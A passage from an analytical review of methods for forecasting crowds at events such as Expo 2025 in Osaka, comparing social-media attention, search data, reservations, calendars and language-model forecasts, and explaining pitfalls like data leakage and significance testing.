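
The gain looks less certain in the other tree models. Compared with counts, likes lowered XGBoost's error by only 1.1% and the random forest's by 1.3%. With the full set of predictors, the errors of the two boosting programs differ by 132 visitors, which is more than the 99 visitors by which likes reduced XGBoost's error. So the choice of software mattered about as much as the choice between counting events and measuring their popularity. With overall popularity, XGBoost's MAE is 9% higher than with counts but its R-squared is the same, which could be a misprint.

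Nobody tested counts and likes together. Likes replaced the counts, so they were a model's only indication that an event was taking place. Using both might have worked better, particularly for the linear models.

Linear regression's R-squared fell from 62.7% to 36.2%, while its MAE rose only 5%. This suggests a few very large errors, probably on days with viral posts. These averages are also a poor measure of how useful the forecasts are to the police, because the study doesn't report a separate error for the busiest days, when a better forecast would help them most.

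### Event types and ways of travelling

Wang and colleagues used SHAP values to measure how much each predictor contributed to the best model's forecasts. These values divide the difference between a forecast and the average forecast among the predictors. The number of days left in a holiday contributed most, and the recent trend, school holidays and temperature also ranked high.

| Type of event | More promotional likes | More word-of-mouth likes |
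|---|---|---|
| Concerts | Higher forecast | Higher forecast |
| Fireworks | Higher forecast | Not measured, as most had one session |
| Exhibitions | Slightly higher forecast | Lower forecast |
| Sports | Little effect | Little effect |

At exhibitions, higher word-of-mouth scores went with fewer visitors. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because exhibitions are busiest in their first days and then quieten down, whatever people write about them. When they split the score to check this, more word of mouth went with more visitors in the first four days, and there was no clear pattern after that. The scoring formula may also contribute to the result, because it gives the highest scores to the late sessions, when exhibitions tend to be emptiest.

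Promotion has a weaker effect for exhibitions partly because visitors can choose among more dates. The exhibitions in the data averaged six sessions, compared with three for other events. As for sport, the researchers think mainland fans can see better competitions at home.

The model was also fitted to arrivals at three border crossings. At the metro crossing, arrivals rose with word of mouth about concerts. Most visitors there come from neighbouring Shenzhen, so they can read about Friday's concert and go on Saturday. High-speed rail passengers, who tend to come from farther away and plan ahead, responded less to word of mouth and more to the promotion of fireworks. Air arrivals followed holidays more closely than events.

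How far ahead social-media data is useful to an operator therefore depends on the route. A rail company can look at likes on promotional posts when it plans extra trains, while the metro should check again each morning during a run of concerts. SHAP values describe a model, but they do not prove that the posts caused the trips, because a star who sells out several nights would attract both likes and passengers.

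### How far the Hong Kong result holds

The main doubt is about when the likes were counted. Wang and colleagues do not say that they used the counts from the forecast date, and they selected the most-liked posts for each event. Both the counts and the choice of posts may therefore reflect how successful the event turned out to be. Such leakage would favour the models that use likes over those that use event counts, since a calendar does not change after the event.

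The models also used observed weather instead of weather forecasts. This probably makes all the errors too small, but every set of predictors had the same advantage.

The researchers chose each model's settings by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best R-squared. For the boosted trees, the published ranges allow 252 combinations. The paper does not mention using separate days for this search. If the researchers used the test days, the chosen settings partly fit random variation in those days, which could easily produce a gain of 1%.

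One setting steadily reduces the weight of past days, reaching zero after 200 days. This was sensible while travel was recovering from the pandemic, but it stops the model from learning from last year's edition of an annual event.

The boosted trees became less accurate as the forecast horizon grew from one day to seven, with MAE rising from 8,549 to 10,512 and R-squared falling from 85.7% to 78.6%. For the seven-day figures, the researchers averaged the forecasts made for each day on different earlier days, including the day before. An operator would not have the complete average until then, so the figures don't measure accuracy a week ahead. The researchers also compared the sets of predictors only at a one-day horizon, so it is unknown whether likes still beat event counts a week ahead, when a city can still arrange shuttle buses. At that point, most of the word of mouth for the last nights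 of a concert run would not exist yet.

### The attendance course of Expo 2025

The world exposition in Osaka was open for 184 days, so word of mouth had far longer to affect attendance than at a concert. The Peninsula's *Expo in Japan records over 25.5 million general visitors* (2025) gives the main attendance figures, which exclude staff and other holders of accreditation passes. Opening day, 13 April, drew 124,339 visitors. Attendance then fell below 100,000 a day and stayed there until late April.

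According to Kyodo News (2025), the recovery began four weeks after the opening, which news of unfinished pavilions had overshadowed. On 28 June, 184,990 people came, a record at the time. There was a large fireworks display that day, according to *大阪・関西万博の最新の状況について* (2025), a report by Japan's economy ministry (METI). Daily attendance stayed above 100,000 from mid-July and above 200,000 from 12 September until the close on 13 October. The highest count was 225,333, on 22 September.

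The organiser's review, Japan Association for the 2025 World Exposition's *２０２５年日本国際博覧会（大阪・関西万博）を終えて* (2026), includes pass holders. On that count, the run of days above 200,000 began on 10 September, and the peak was 248,000 on 12 October. The review also has the dates on which total attendance passed each round number, which give a rough idea of the pace:

| Visitors, with pass holders | Reached on | Days taken | Average per day |
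|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 million | 26 May | 44 | 114,000 |
| Second 5 million | 29 June | 34 | 147,000 |
| Third 5 million | 6 August | 38 | 132,000 |
| Fourth 5 million | 5 September | 30 | 167,000 |
| Fifth 5 million | 27 September | 22 | 227,000 |

Attendance rose in late spring, slipped in the first half of summer and then climbed steeply. Kyodo News reported that ticket sales slowed from late June, when the intense heat arrived. The organiser put on small fireworks displays every day from 19 July to 31 August, so the programme, the weather and the reviews all changed during the same period.

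### Good reviews or the last chance to go

The Japan Times' *Osaka Expo visitors exceed 25 million* (2025) attributed the growth in attendance to positive reviews spreading on social media. The Star's *Osaka Expo draws over 25 million visitors ahead of closing* (2025), a Kyodo report, also credited social media and word of mouth. In Adnkronos' *Social Media Buoys Osaka Expo after Turbulent Start* (2025), a government official said the Expo became popular "mainly thanks to social media".

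On 8 September, Jiji Press attributed the new daily attendance record to people rushing to visit before the Expo ended (*Daily visitors to Osaka Expo hit record 200,000*, 2025). But five weeks later it credited the reviews (*Osaka Expo Draws 25.57 M. Visitors in 184 Days*, 2025).

The late-spring rise is the best evidence for word of mouth, because it came months before the closing date, too early for a last-minute rush. Ticket sales are also consistent with word of mouth. The organiser sold about 9.69 million tickets before the opening, fewer than expected, and 12.56 million during the run, according to METI's *大阪・関西万博の開催実績及び成果の整理（案）* (2026). The ministry credits favourable posts by visitors but doesn't show that the buyers had read them. Better weather or the end of the bad news about pavilions could also have helped.

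Word of mouth explains the September surge less well. *大阪・関西万博の開催状況* (Cabinet Secretariat and METI, 2025) records that the organiser had sold 21.43 million tickets by 12 September. That was about 96% of the final total. The remaining 32 days brought more than 6.4 million visits but fewer than a million further ticket sales, so most of these visitors must have already held a ticket or a pass. Posts may have persuaded them to buy it in June, but the closing date is a more likely reason for using it in September.

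Ticket sales are an imperfect measure of demand this late in the run, because people had less reason to buy a ticket once entry slots were hard to get. According to METI, every slot was taken at the very end. Kyodo News' *Osaka expo wraps up 6-month run after drawing over 25 million visitors* (2025) reported that some ticket holders could not reserve entry at all. From mid-September, attendance therefore partly reflects how many people the organiser let in, and greater enthusiasm could hardly have raised it.

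Visitors' willingness to recommend the Expo did not rise with the surge in attendance either. In the organiser's survey, which METI reproduces, the share who would recommend it to friends, family or on social media was 72.7% in August, 58.0% in September and 69.2% in October. Crowding probably caused the dip. Applying August's share to the pace of the fourth five million visitors gives about 121,000 people a day willing to recommend the Expo, and applying September's share to the pace of the fifth gives about 132,000. That is a rise of 9%, while attendance rose by 36%. Word of mouth takes time to act, so August's happier visitors may also have brought in September's crowds.

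Some economists expected the surge without looking at social-media posts. On 29 August, 稲田, 野村 and colleagues (2025), in *大阪・関西万博の経済効果*, allowed for faster growth in the second half because earlier expositions had followed that pattern. In mid-September, an economist quoted in The Nation's *Visitors to Osaka Expo likely to exceed break-even line of 22 million* (2025) expected more than 25 million visitors if numbers kept rising as they had at the 2005 exposition in Aichi, and he thought cooler weather would help. The final total was 25.58 million. Word of mouth may still have mattered, since visitors to Aichi also talked to their friends, but a forecaster could get close without measuring it.

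The most likely explanation is a combination of the two, in which good reports helped to sell tickets from May onwards and the approaching end of the event determined when many people used their tickets.

### Data that would separate the two

Daily attendance alone cannot show how much each cause contributed, because both would make it rise towards the end. More detailed records could:

| Record | If recent reviews drove the surge | If the closing date drove it |
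|---|---|---|
| Date of ticket purchase | Many September visitors bought recently | Most bought weeks or months earlier |
| Number of earlier visits | The share of first-time visitors grows | Pass holders also return for a last visit |
| Visitors' home area and age | Growth is strongest where people saw more posts | Growth is similar in most groups |
| Posts per visitor, and their tone | They rise before bookings do | They stay flat or fall as bookings rise |

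Much of this data already exists. The organiser's visitor accounts show where people live and how often they came, which was 2.3 times on average and 11.8 times for season-pass holders. *2025年大阪・関西万博の来場者（国内居住･一般来場者）分析* (遠香, 2025) used phone-location data to estimate domestic visitors by home area, age and sex. Weekly versions of these estimates could be compared with the spread of posts in each region. The organiser also used AI during the event to classify posts on X and Instagram as positive or negative. Comparing the daily results with when people made their reservations would show whether sentiment or reservations changed first.

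An electrical fault on the evening of 13 August might provide the cleanest test. It stopped the only metro line to the island, stranding up to about 38,000 people, and the organiser opened pavilions to them and handed out water. If posts about that night spread widely, they created a surge in discussion whose timing was unrelated to the closing date. Researchers could check whether bookings over the next few days changed more in places where more people had seen the posts. This would measure the effect of one unusual story, though, not of ordinary praise for the food or the pavilions.

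Until someone does this, a model of a long event should include the number of days left before posts are added as a predictor. Otherwise its estimate of the posts' effect will include the closing rush. The Hong Kong score would be especially misleading because, over 184 daily sessions, it would grow about eightfold between the middle of the run and the last day even if the same number of likes followed each session.

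## Ticket reservations and event calendars as rival predictors

Organisers can easily count the days until an event closes, and at the Osaka expo the closing date probably explains more of the September surge than the posts do. Organisers usually also know who is performing, how many tickets they have sold and how many people have reserved a place for each day. An attention signal helps them only if it improves a forecast that already uses this information.

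Many studies compare attention with a much weaker baseline. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), a literature review, describes a model of total takings for 50 films. R-squared was 0.68 with only the number of cinemas showing each film and 0.88 with data from the films' Facebook pages. The review objects that nobody systematically compared the Facebook data with the other predictors a serious forecaster would use.

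### Five rivals, from calendar to reservation

The table lists the main rivals in order of how closely they measure attendance.

| Information | What it tells a forecaster | Usually available | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event calendar | An event takes place | Months ahead | How popular it is |
| Event description | Who performs, for whom, in how large a venue | Weeks to months ahead | Whether people want to go this time |
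| Weather forecast | Whether rain or heat may keep people away | A few days ahead | How many would come in good weather |
| Ticket sales | How many people have paid | Once sales open | The day, if tickets are undated |
| Dated reservations | How many people plan to enter on a given day | Once booking opens | No-shows and late changes |

Likes on an announcement are closest to a description, because they reflect interest in an event without indicating who will attend. Route searches for a given day and hour are more like reservations, though the people searching haven't committed to going.

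An event calendar can be a strong rival to online attention as a predictor. In *Forecasting of the Montreal Subway Smart Card Entry Logs with Event Data*, Toqué, Côme and colleagues (2020) forecast the number of passengers entering each of Montreal's 68 metro stations in each 15-minute interval, up to a year ahead. They trained their models on data from 2015 and 2016 and tested them on data from 2017. The best model, a random forest, had a root mean squared error of 153 passengers on event days when given only the month, the weekday and the holidays. Adding the events' start and end times lowered the error to 138, and sorting the events into ten categories lowered it to 125.

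That is a reduction of 19%, but the MAE fell by only 6%. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the calendar seems to have prevented some very large misses, such as failing to predict a concert crowd at 11 p.m. Misses like these leave people stranded on a platform. The model can't distinguish two concerts at the same arena except by date and time, even if one sells out and the other is half empty. It also can't use a listing for a station that has never hosted an event.

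Weather forecasts help identify when an otherwise popular event may lose visitors. At the mountain park in Fukui, they provided most of the possible gain in prediction accuracy three days ahead, but less than a quarter of it six days ahead.

### Event descriptions and language models

An event's description can distinguish a superstar from a local band. *Exploring Large Language Models for Human Mobility Prediction under Public Events* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this information helps forecast the next day's taxi pickups and drop-offs within 220 metres of Barclays Center, a Brooklyn arena with about 19,000 seats for basketball.

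GPT-4 first condensed each listing into a category and a short summary, adding background on the performers from its training data. It then forecast the next day's taxi trips from the past 28 days of events and trips, and from each day's difference from a normal day without events. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE), in taxi trips, on 149 event days.

| Information about events | GPT-4 | Boosted trees |
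|---|---|---|
| None | 134.0 | 101.9 |
| Number of events | 93.4 | 84.0 |
| Number and times | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| Number, times and descriptions | 66.3 | 80.2 |

Including event descriptions cut GPT-4's error by 24% but the tree-based model's error by only 5%. The tree-based model received each description as a mixture of topics, which can't show that one singer is far more famous than another. For both models, including the number of events reduced the error more than the descriptions did.

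Event descriptions also help a model find comparable days. To forecast pickups for a Katy Perry concert in July 2014, GPT-4 took the extra trips from her concert the night before and added them to the normal number. It forecast 562 pickups, and the tree-based forecast was 462. The actual number was 555.

GPT-4's reasoning was less reliable than its forecasts. Before a basketball All-Star event, it averaged 410, 238 and 307 extra pickups and got 296 instead of 318. It made a larger mistake with the drop-offs. Both mistakes happened to bring the forecasts closer to the true numbers.

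The test probably overstates how well GPT-4 would have done at the time. The events took place in 2014 and 2015, but the model's training data ran to April 2023 and could include information about which performers later became famous. A fair test would use events that took place after the training data ends.

Liang and colleagues did not compare event descriptions with search or social-media activity as predictors. The two probably provide overlapping information, because a language model is trained on text that reflects how famous a singer is. But that text can't show that a song became a hit after training ended, while searches and likes respond within days. Search and social-media data may therefore improve predictions most for new performers and sudden changes in popularity.

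A study published by LY Corporation, the company behind Yahoo! JAPAN, used descriptions to forecast crowds at a wider range of events. In *Are Crowded Events Forecastable from Promotional Announcements with Large Language Models?*, Anno, Tenore and colleagues (2024) present EventOutlook, which uses a language model to pick out details of an announcement that might draw a crowd and turns them into a predictor. In tests on a year of event information from 24 Japanese venues, it outperformed existing models for forecasting events and crowds. They also tested it on venues that were not in the training data, which matters for a festival that moves to a new site. The abstract reports no comparison with searches, posts or likes.

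Language models can guess attendance without past counts. In *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience*, Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the names and venues of 12 real events and whether each had sold out. They needed the estimates to prepare mobile networks for crowds. Attendance ranged from about 600 to 90,000, and nearly all the estimates for large events were within 20% of the actual figure.

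The larger errors were mostly overestimates for events that had not sold out, because the models relied on venue size. For a West Ham football match against Viborg, they reserved over 50% more network capacity than the crowd required. Search volume might help identify events with many empty seats, but the organiser's ticket count would do so more directly. The models' training data may also have included published attendance figures for some of these events.

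*SeMob*, which covers a total of 911 events in California, comes closest to comparing event descriptions with public attention. It tested basic event information and public reaction on Twitter separately, each against a model without any text. Both improved forecasts of road traffic for the next hour. Basic information gave a fairly steady gain, while public reaction helped most close to the venue and over longer periods around the event. These tests don't show whether public reaction adds anything once the model includes the basic information. The forecasts also use the latest traffic data, which a planner working a week ahead doesn't have.

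### Ticket sales

Buying a ticket is a stronger commitment than liking a post, but it can be hard to estimate visits from total sales. On 22 September 2025, Bernama's *Osaka Expo* (2025) reported that more than 1.3 million tickets for the exposition remained unused. The organiser had sold 21.86 million and counted 20.53 million general visitors.

If the reported figure comes from that subtraction, it is too low. A season pass counts as one ticket but allows many visits, and holders averaged 11.8 by the end of the run. At that rate, 100,000 passes would add about 1.1 million more visits than tickets, and the subtraction would undercount unused ordinary tickets by the same number. Forecasters could have expected this many repeat visits, because season-pass buyers at the 2005 exposition in Aichi had averaged 11, according to a column in Habikino city's newsletter.

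Even a correct count of unused tickets doesn't show when people will use them. For a one-night concert the date is obvious, but for a six-month exposition a forecaster needs reservations for each day.

### Reservations at Expo 2025

Visitors to the Osaka expo generally had to reserve a date and time of entry. According to METI, booking opened six months before each day and was first come, first served. Visitors could move their reservations, so the number for a given day went down as well as up.

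Yang and colleagues, some of whom worked for the organiser, used these reservations to forecast hourly entries. They had entry records and repeated snapshots of the reservations from 23 April to 17 September 2025. Between May and August, daily attendance correlated above 0.90 with the number of reservations, even when they used the count from ten days earlier. Daily attendance correlated much more weakly with past attendance.

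Reservations can correlate highly with attendance even when some people with reservations do not come. If exactly 80% of each day's reservation holders came, the correlation would be perfect, but a forecaster who counted every reservation as a visitor would be 25% too high. Multiplying the reservations by 0.8 would correct the forecast.

The researchers also examined individual dates, including a rainy day, an air show and a fireworks festival, and found that bookings responded strongly to the weather and to special events. They argue that reservations therefore already reflect weather forecasts and promotion, and that a forecaster need not collect those data separately.

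Online attention can help predict attendance before people book, but it becomes redundant once they have reservations. Suppose someone searches for an expo on Tuesday and reserves a place on Thursday. A forecast made on Wednesday can include the search but not the reservation. By Friday, the forecaster can count the reservation, and the search adds no new information about that person.

### How the Expo model works

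The model is a small Transformer, a neural network that learns how strongly each part of its input should influence the others. Its encoder processes hourly entries from the past 1 to 14 days. Its decoder processes reservations for the days ahead and combines them with relevant patterns from the past entries. Both also receive the hour, weekday, day of the month and month.

A final step produces the forecast for each hour h. With three neighbouring hours, it is roughly:

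forecast(h) = b(h) + r(h) · [k₁ · a(h−1) + k₂ · a(h) + k₃ · a(h+1)]

Here, *a* is the number of reservations. The weights *k* add up to 1 and spread the reservations over neighbouring hours, since people may enter earlier or later than they booked. The factor *r*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model relies on reservations, and *b* is the number of visitors the model adds regardless of reservations.

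If three successive hours have 8,000, 10,000 and 6,000 reservations, and the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the weighted average is 8,500. Multiplying this by r = 0.9 and adding b = 500 gives a forecast of 8,150 entries for the middle hour.

Yang and colleagues trained the model on the first 80% of the period and tested it on the rest, about the last 30 days. One version forecast all entries together, and another forecast the east and west gates separately. The table shows the MAE when the encoder received the past seven days of data.

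| Days forecast | All entries together | Two gates separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,114 | 817 |
| 3 | 1,229 | 820 |
| 5 | 1,167 | 746 |
| 7 | 1,421 | 859 |
| 14 | 1,768 | 965 |

Each row averages the errors over the whole period forecast, so the five-day figure includes the forecast for the next day. The researchers also compared the two-gate version with other models at the five-day horizon:

| Model | MAE |
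|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1,171 |
| Long short-term memory | 1,119 |
| Gated recurrent unit, a simpler version of it | 954 |
| Temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the series | 779 |
| Transformer | 746 |

These figures are almost certainly errors in visitors per hour, although the paper labels them as errors in daily attendance. The model forecasts hourly attendance, and its training minimises the average hourly error. Daily attendance was well above 100,000 in the test period, so a daily error of 746 would be under 1%, which is implausibly small for forecasts up to five days ahead.

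### How much the Expo results show

The Transformer's error is 36% lower than ARIMA's but only 4.3% lower than the next-best model's, though the paper's text gives the second figure as 5.9%. The text also reports a 44.9% reduction in percentage error, while the published figures give 40.6%. Neither estimate of that reduction is useful, because a few hours with almost no entries dominate the average, with some percentage errors exceeding 500,000.

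A gain of 33 visitors an hour could easily be due to chance. With one day of past entries as input, the version for all entries had an MAE of 2,031 over five days but 1,450 over seven. Forecasting further ahead should not reduce the error by almost 600 visitors, so the results probably depend heavily on the particular training run. The researchers trained with only one random seed, and repeating the runs with other seeds would show how much the errors vary.

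It is also unclear whether the rival models received the reservations. If they did, the comparison shows how well different models use the same data. If they didn't, a convolutional network using only past entries came within 33 visitors of a Transformer that also had reservations, which would suggest that reservations add little. Nobody tested the Transformer without reservations, which would have shown how much they add.

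The researchers also tested the model using only reservations and the calendar, without past entries. For all entries, this version had an MAE of 1,243, compared with 1,167 for the full model. Adding past entries therefore reduced the error by about 6%, so the forecast from reservations and the calendar alone was almost as good. The comparison does not include an even simpler baseline, which would multiply each day's reservations by the usual share of people who turn up.

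The advantage of forecasting the gates separately depends on how the researchers calculated the error. If 746 is the error in the two gates' combined total, it is 36% lower than the error of 1,167 from forecasting all entries together. If 746 is the average error at each gate, the error in the total could be as high as 1,492, which would happen if both forecasts always missed in the same direction. If the errors were independent and similar in size, the error in the total would be about 1,055, and the advantage would shrink to around 10%.

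The paper doesn't specify which snapshot of the reservations each forecast used. A snapshot taken after the information cut-off would include later bookings and make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

Yang and colleagues argue that adding outside data such as weather and social media often makes forecasts unreliable when there is little history to learn from. This is plausible when dozens of predictors are added to a model trained on about 118 days of data. But they tested neither weather nor social media, and a single daily search index would add only one predictor. Their results support using reservations where they exist, but don't justify ruling out online attention as a predictor.

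### When reservations are missing or misleading

Many of the largest crowds gather without reservations. Xin, Hoogendoorn-Lanser and Hoogendoorn (2026), in *Short-term crowd forecasting for SAIL2025*, studied one such event, an open-air maritime festival that normally brings millions of visitors to the centre of Amsterdam every five years. The pandemic forced the organisers to cancel the 2020 edition, so the latest attendance figures were ten years old in 2025. Searches and posts may be the only information about how popular the new edition of such an event is, although the relation between attention and attendance may also have changed since the last one.

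Some events take reservations but open booking late. If a fair opens booking only one week ahead, a forecast made two weeks ahead can't use reservation data. At Osaka, booking opened early enough to cover every forecast horizon from one hour to four weeks.

Forecasters have to scale up early reservations to estimate the final total, and data on online attention may help them choose the scaling factor. Suppose 20,000 people have reserved places two weeks before a fair, and 40% of reservations are usually made by then. The forecast is 50,000. If the organiser announced a famous guest yesterday, many interested people will not have booked yet, and the 20,000 may be only 32% of the final number. The correct forecast would then be 62,500. A jump in searches could help the forecaster recognise that the usual share no longer applies.

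Late buyers cause a similar problem on the last day. At Osaka, an office outside the gates sold same-day tickets when that day's slots had room, according to the city's visitor guide. Advance reservations would not include these visitors, but some of them probably looked up the route or opening hours that morning. Route searches are likely to be more useful than social-media likes for predicting how many late buyers will come.

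Reservations miss season-pass holders only if holders can enter without booking. At Osaka, holders of the summer pass needed a dated reservation, according to Moriguchi city's guide to the pass, so they appeared in the booking data. At a fair where holders can walk in, searches may not fill the gap, since regulars search less. Counts of pass holders on similar days would probably work better.

Online attention is also unlikely to help much in predicting no-shows. Suppose 20,000 people reserve free places at an outdoor concert. If the usual 10% stay away, 18,000 come, but if heavy rain keeps 40% away, only 12,000 do. Searches may even rise before the rain as people check whether the concert will go ahead. A weather forecast and no-show rates from earlier rainy events are better predictors.

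Once every place is taken, as at the end of the expo, reservations no longer measure demand. A forecaster can then estimate attendance by subtracting the expected no-shows from the total number of places. At a stadium concert, however, police might still use unusually high online attention to anticipate that fans without tickets will gather outside.

The value of search and social-media attention also depends on who is forecasting, because the organiser holds the reservation data. In Osaka, organisers and transport operators worked closely together. From 12 July, the metro ran extra daytime trains when reservations were high, according to Osaka's prefectural and city governments. A bus company or neighbouring town without access to the bookings might have only a public calendar. Search data could be worth adding to its forecast even if it would contribute nothing to the organiser's own model.

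## Testing whether attention improves a forecast

A bus company can test whether search data would improve its forecasts by forecasting past events with and without that data. The test is fair only if no forecast uses data from after its cut-off and the forecast without search data includes everything else the company would know.

### A stepwise comparison

1. Set the information cut-off according to the decision. If the company has to order shuttle buses a week ahead, every test forecast stops seven days before the event.
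2. Collect each input as it stood at the cut-off, including the weather forecast and the number of bookings.
3. Fit the model to data from before the first cut-off and forecast the target day. Then move the cut-off forward, refit the model and forecast again.
4. Run the whole test several times, adding information in this order: recent attendance, the calendar and weather forecast, bookings if there are any, and finally attention.
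5. Compare the last two models on the same days.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses the term *rolling origin* for a cut-off that moves forward. For a 184-day exposition, keeping the first 60 days for the first fit leaves 118 week-ahead test forecasts. An annual festival with eight past editions has only three test forecasts if the first fit needs five editions. Choices such as the number of lags or the size of the trees must also rely only on data from before each cut-off.

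Hewamalage and colleagues emphasize comparing forecasts with simple benchmarks, such as repeating the latest value. If a series changes only by unpredictable steps, no method can beat that benchmark except by luck.

In an invented example, an exhibition centre tests a year of forecasts, with 20 event days and 345 ordinary days:

| Information in the model | MAE, event days | MAE, ordinary days | MAE, all days |
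|---|---|---|---|
| Recent attendance | 20,000 | 1,500 | 2,514 |
| Plus calendar and weather forecast | 12,000 | 1,050 | 1,650 |
| Plus bookings | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,493 |
| Plus attention | 6,000 | 1,100 | 1,368 |

The error on event days falls by 70% from the first row to the last, but only the last step, from 10,000 to 6,000, measures what attention adds. If the centre had added attention straight after recent attendance, attention would have appeared to produce some of the improvement that came from the calendar, because searches also rise before listed events. The study of tweets about Tokyo venues has this weakness because none of its comparison models included an event calendar.

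### Separate scores for event days

In the last step of the example, adding attention to the forecast reduces the error by 40% on event days, but the overall MAE falls by only 8%. The error falls by 4,000 visitors on each of the 20 event days, or 80,000 in total, but rises by 100 on each of the 345 ordinary days, or 34,500 in total. The increase on ordinary days therefore offsets 43% of the reduction on event days.

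Forecasters should report the two groups separately. They can also use the attention model only on days with a listed event and the simpler model on all other days, which would reduce the overall MAE to 1,274. Because there are only 20 event days, a list of every miss would be short.

A test should take its event days from the calendar as it stood at the cut-off, not from the attendance figures. If it includes only days that turned out to be crowded, a model that forecasts too many people every day will look accurate.

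### How later information gets into a test

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reconstructing past data as they stood when a forecast was due. If a stadium corrects Saturday's gate count the following Thursday, a test forecast dated Monday has to use the uncorrected figure.

A search index that sets the peak of each download to 100 can leak information about that peak into earlier weeks. Suppose two editions of a festival each had 50 searches per million three weeks before opening. Searches later peaked at 100 per million for the first edition, which drew 20,000 people, and at 500 for the second, which drew 80,000. If a researcher downloads the index for each edition separately afterwards, the early values are 50 and 10, and a model trained on them can link a low early index to a large crowd. That rule doesn't work in a live forecast because the peak hasn't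 happened yet.

Using one scale for all editions is much less harmful, because a linear regression can usually compensate for a constant factor by changing its coefficient. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026), for example, joined 1,919 days of search data and then rescaled each term over the full period.

Smoothing can also leak later data into a forecast. A seven-day average centred on the Wednesday before a Saturday fireworks display includes searches from the day of the display. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, point out that several earlier studies smoothed their entire series in this way, which may have made the gains look larger than a live forecaster could achieve. Their method smooths the data again as new data arrive, using only what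 is available at that point.

Likes are a problem for such a test when they are counted after the event. Suppose two concerts each have 2,000 likes a week beforehand. One goes very well and has 8,000 a month later, while the other has 2,500. The later counts distinguish the two concerts, but a forecaster working a week ahead would not have had them.

Leakage can also come from the choice of keywords. Among 100 search terms unrelated to a fair, about one will have a correlation stronger than 0.83, positive or negative, with attendance at eight past editions. If the organiser picks that term using all eight editions and then tests it on the last three, those three have already influenced the choice.

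Cebrian and Domenech made a similar choice in their study of overnight stays in rural Spain. They compared 12 combinations of search term and category over the whole period from 2012 to early 2020, including the test period, and kept four of those with the strongest correlations. This should have favoured the search data, but the models with searches still forecast worse than those without, which makes the negative result more convincing.

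Testing with observed weather instead of weather forecasts can hide a real gain from attention data or exaggerate one. On the day before a fireworks display, searches for "fireworks cancelled" might improve a live forecast by showing that people expect a storm, but they add little to a model that already includes the observed storm.

Finally, sessions of the same event may be split between the training and test data. If a model is trained on Friday and Sunday of a three-night concert and tested on Saturday, it can identify the concert by its likes and forecast roughly the average of the other two nights. That doesn't show how well it would forecast a new singer's concert. All sessions of an event should stay in the same set, unless the aim is to update forecasts during a run, in which case a forecast for Saturday can use data from Friday but not from Sunday.

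Ordinary cross-validation often splits sessions this way. It divides the data into parts and tests the model on each part in turn, after training it on the others. As *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) explains, when the data are in time order, all but one of these rounds train the model on data from after the test days. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared three ways of dividing the data for a neural network. Ten-part cross-validation was the most vulnerable to leakage, which in some cases made the root mean squared error look more than 20% better.

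### Series that merely rise together

A search index and attendance may be closely correlated just because both have grown. The figures below are invented.

| Edition | Visitors | Change | Search index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | – | 40 | – |
| 2 | 22,000 | +2,000 | 46 | +6 |
| 3 | 23,000 | +1,000 | 57 | +11 |
| 4 | 26,000 | +3,000 | 62 | +5 |
| 5 | 27,000 | +1,000 | 75 | +13 |
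| 6 | 30,000 | +3,000 | 80 | +5 |

The correlation between attendance and searches is 0.97, but the correlation between their year-to-year changes is −0.94. Attendance grew least in the years when searches grew most. A regression on the levels would still give a slope of about 230 extra visitors per index point.

Bokelmann and Lessmann (2019), in *Spurious patterns in Google Trends data*, analysed how misleading patterns in the search index affect forecasts of tourism demand in Germany. According to *Tourism Demand Forecasting* (2020), these patterns include changes in search behaviour and in total search volume. Because the index measures a term's share of all searches, it falls for every travel term when people start using Google for many more everyday questions. If a festival happens to lose visitors in the same years, its attendance will seem to follow the index.

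Changes in how Google samples searches can have the same effect. Djorno and colleagues cite evidence that a new sampling strategy raised reported search volumes in January 2022. Many festivals returned that year after the pandemic, so a model trained on data from 2019 to 2023 could wrongly link the increase from Google's change to larger crowds.

The simplest check is whether changes in searches go with changes in attendance. With daily data, the seasonal pattern must also be removed, since searches and visits may both rise every summer. In the Spanish study, the best search term had a correlation of 0.71 with overnight stays before Cebrian and Domenech removed the seasonal pattern and took differences. The term did not improve the forecasts made afterwards.

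### Is the gain more than luck?

The usual check on whether a gain could be due to chance is the *Diebold–Mariano test*. For each forecast, it subtracts the error of one model from that of the other, using absolute or squared errors. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives the formula:

DM = d̄ ÷ √(V ÷ n), with V = γ₀ + 2 · (γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here d̄ is the average difference, n is the number of forecasts and γ₀ is the variance of the differences. The terms γ₁ to γₕ₋₁ are covariances between differences one to h − 1 days apart. They are needed because forecasts made a week ahead on neighbouring days tend to have similar errors, since the same surprise affects all of them.

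At the exhibition centre, adding attention data to the forecast reduces the average error on event days by 4,000 visitors. Suppose that this reduction varies between events with a standard deviation of 8,000, and that the events are far enough apart for the covariances to be zero. With 20 events, the test statistic is 4,000 ÷ (8,000 ÷ √20), or about 2.24, just above the 2.09 needed for significance at the 5% level. With five events, the statistic falls to 1.12 and the threshold rises to 2.78.

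A model that forecasts all five events more accurately than another may not be the better model. If the two are equally good, one of them will be more accurate at all five about 6% of the time. An organiser with five editions can pool them with comparable events in other towns, but a single exceptional year may still account for most of the improvement in accuracy.

Daily data from a long event provide more test days, but those days are not all independent. A common small-sample correction multiplies the test statistic by √((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1) ÷ n) ÷ n), where n is the number of test days and h is the number of days ahead being forecast. For forecasts seven days ahead, this lowers the statistic by about 6% with 100 test days and by about a third with 20.

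The test also assumes that the link between today's difference and later ones fades quickly. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that the test is less likely to detect a real improvement when this link is strong, which can happen when the rival is a naive forecast. During the final surge at an exposition, a forecast that copies last week's count would be too low for weeks, and a forecaster would learn much less from 30 such days than from 30 separate events.

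#### Nested models

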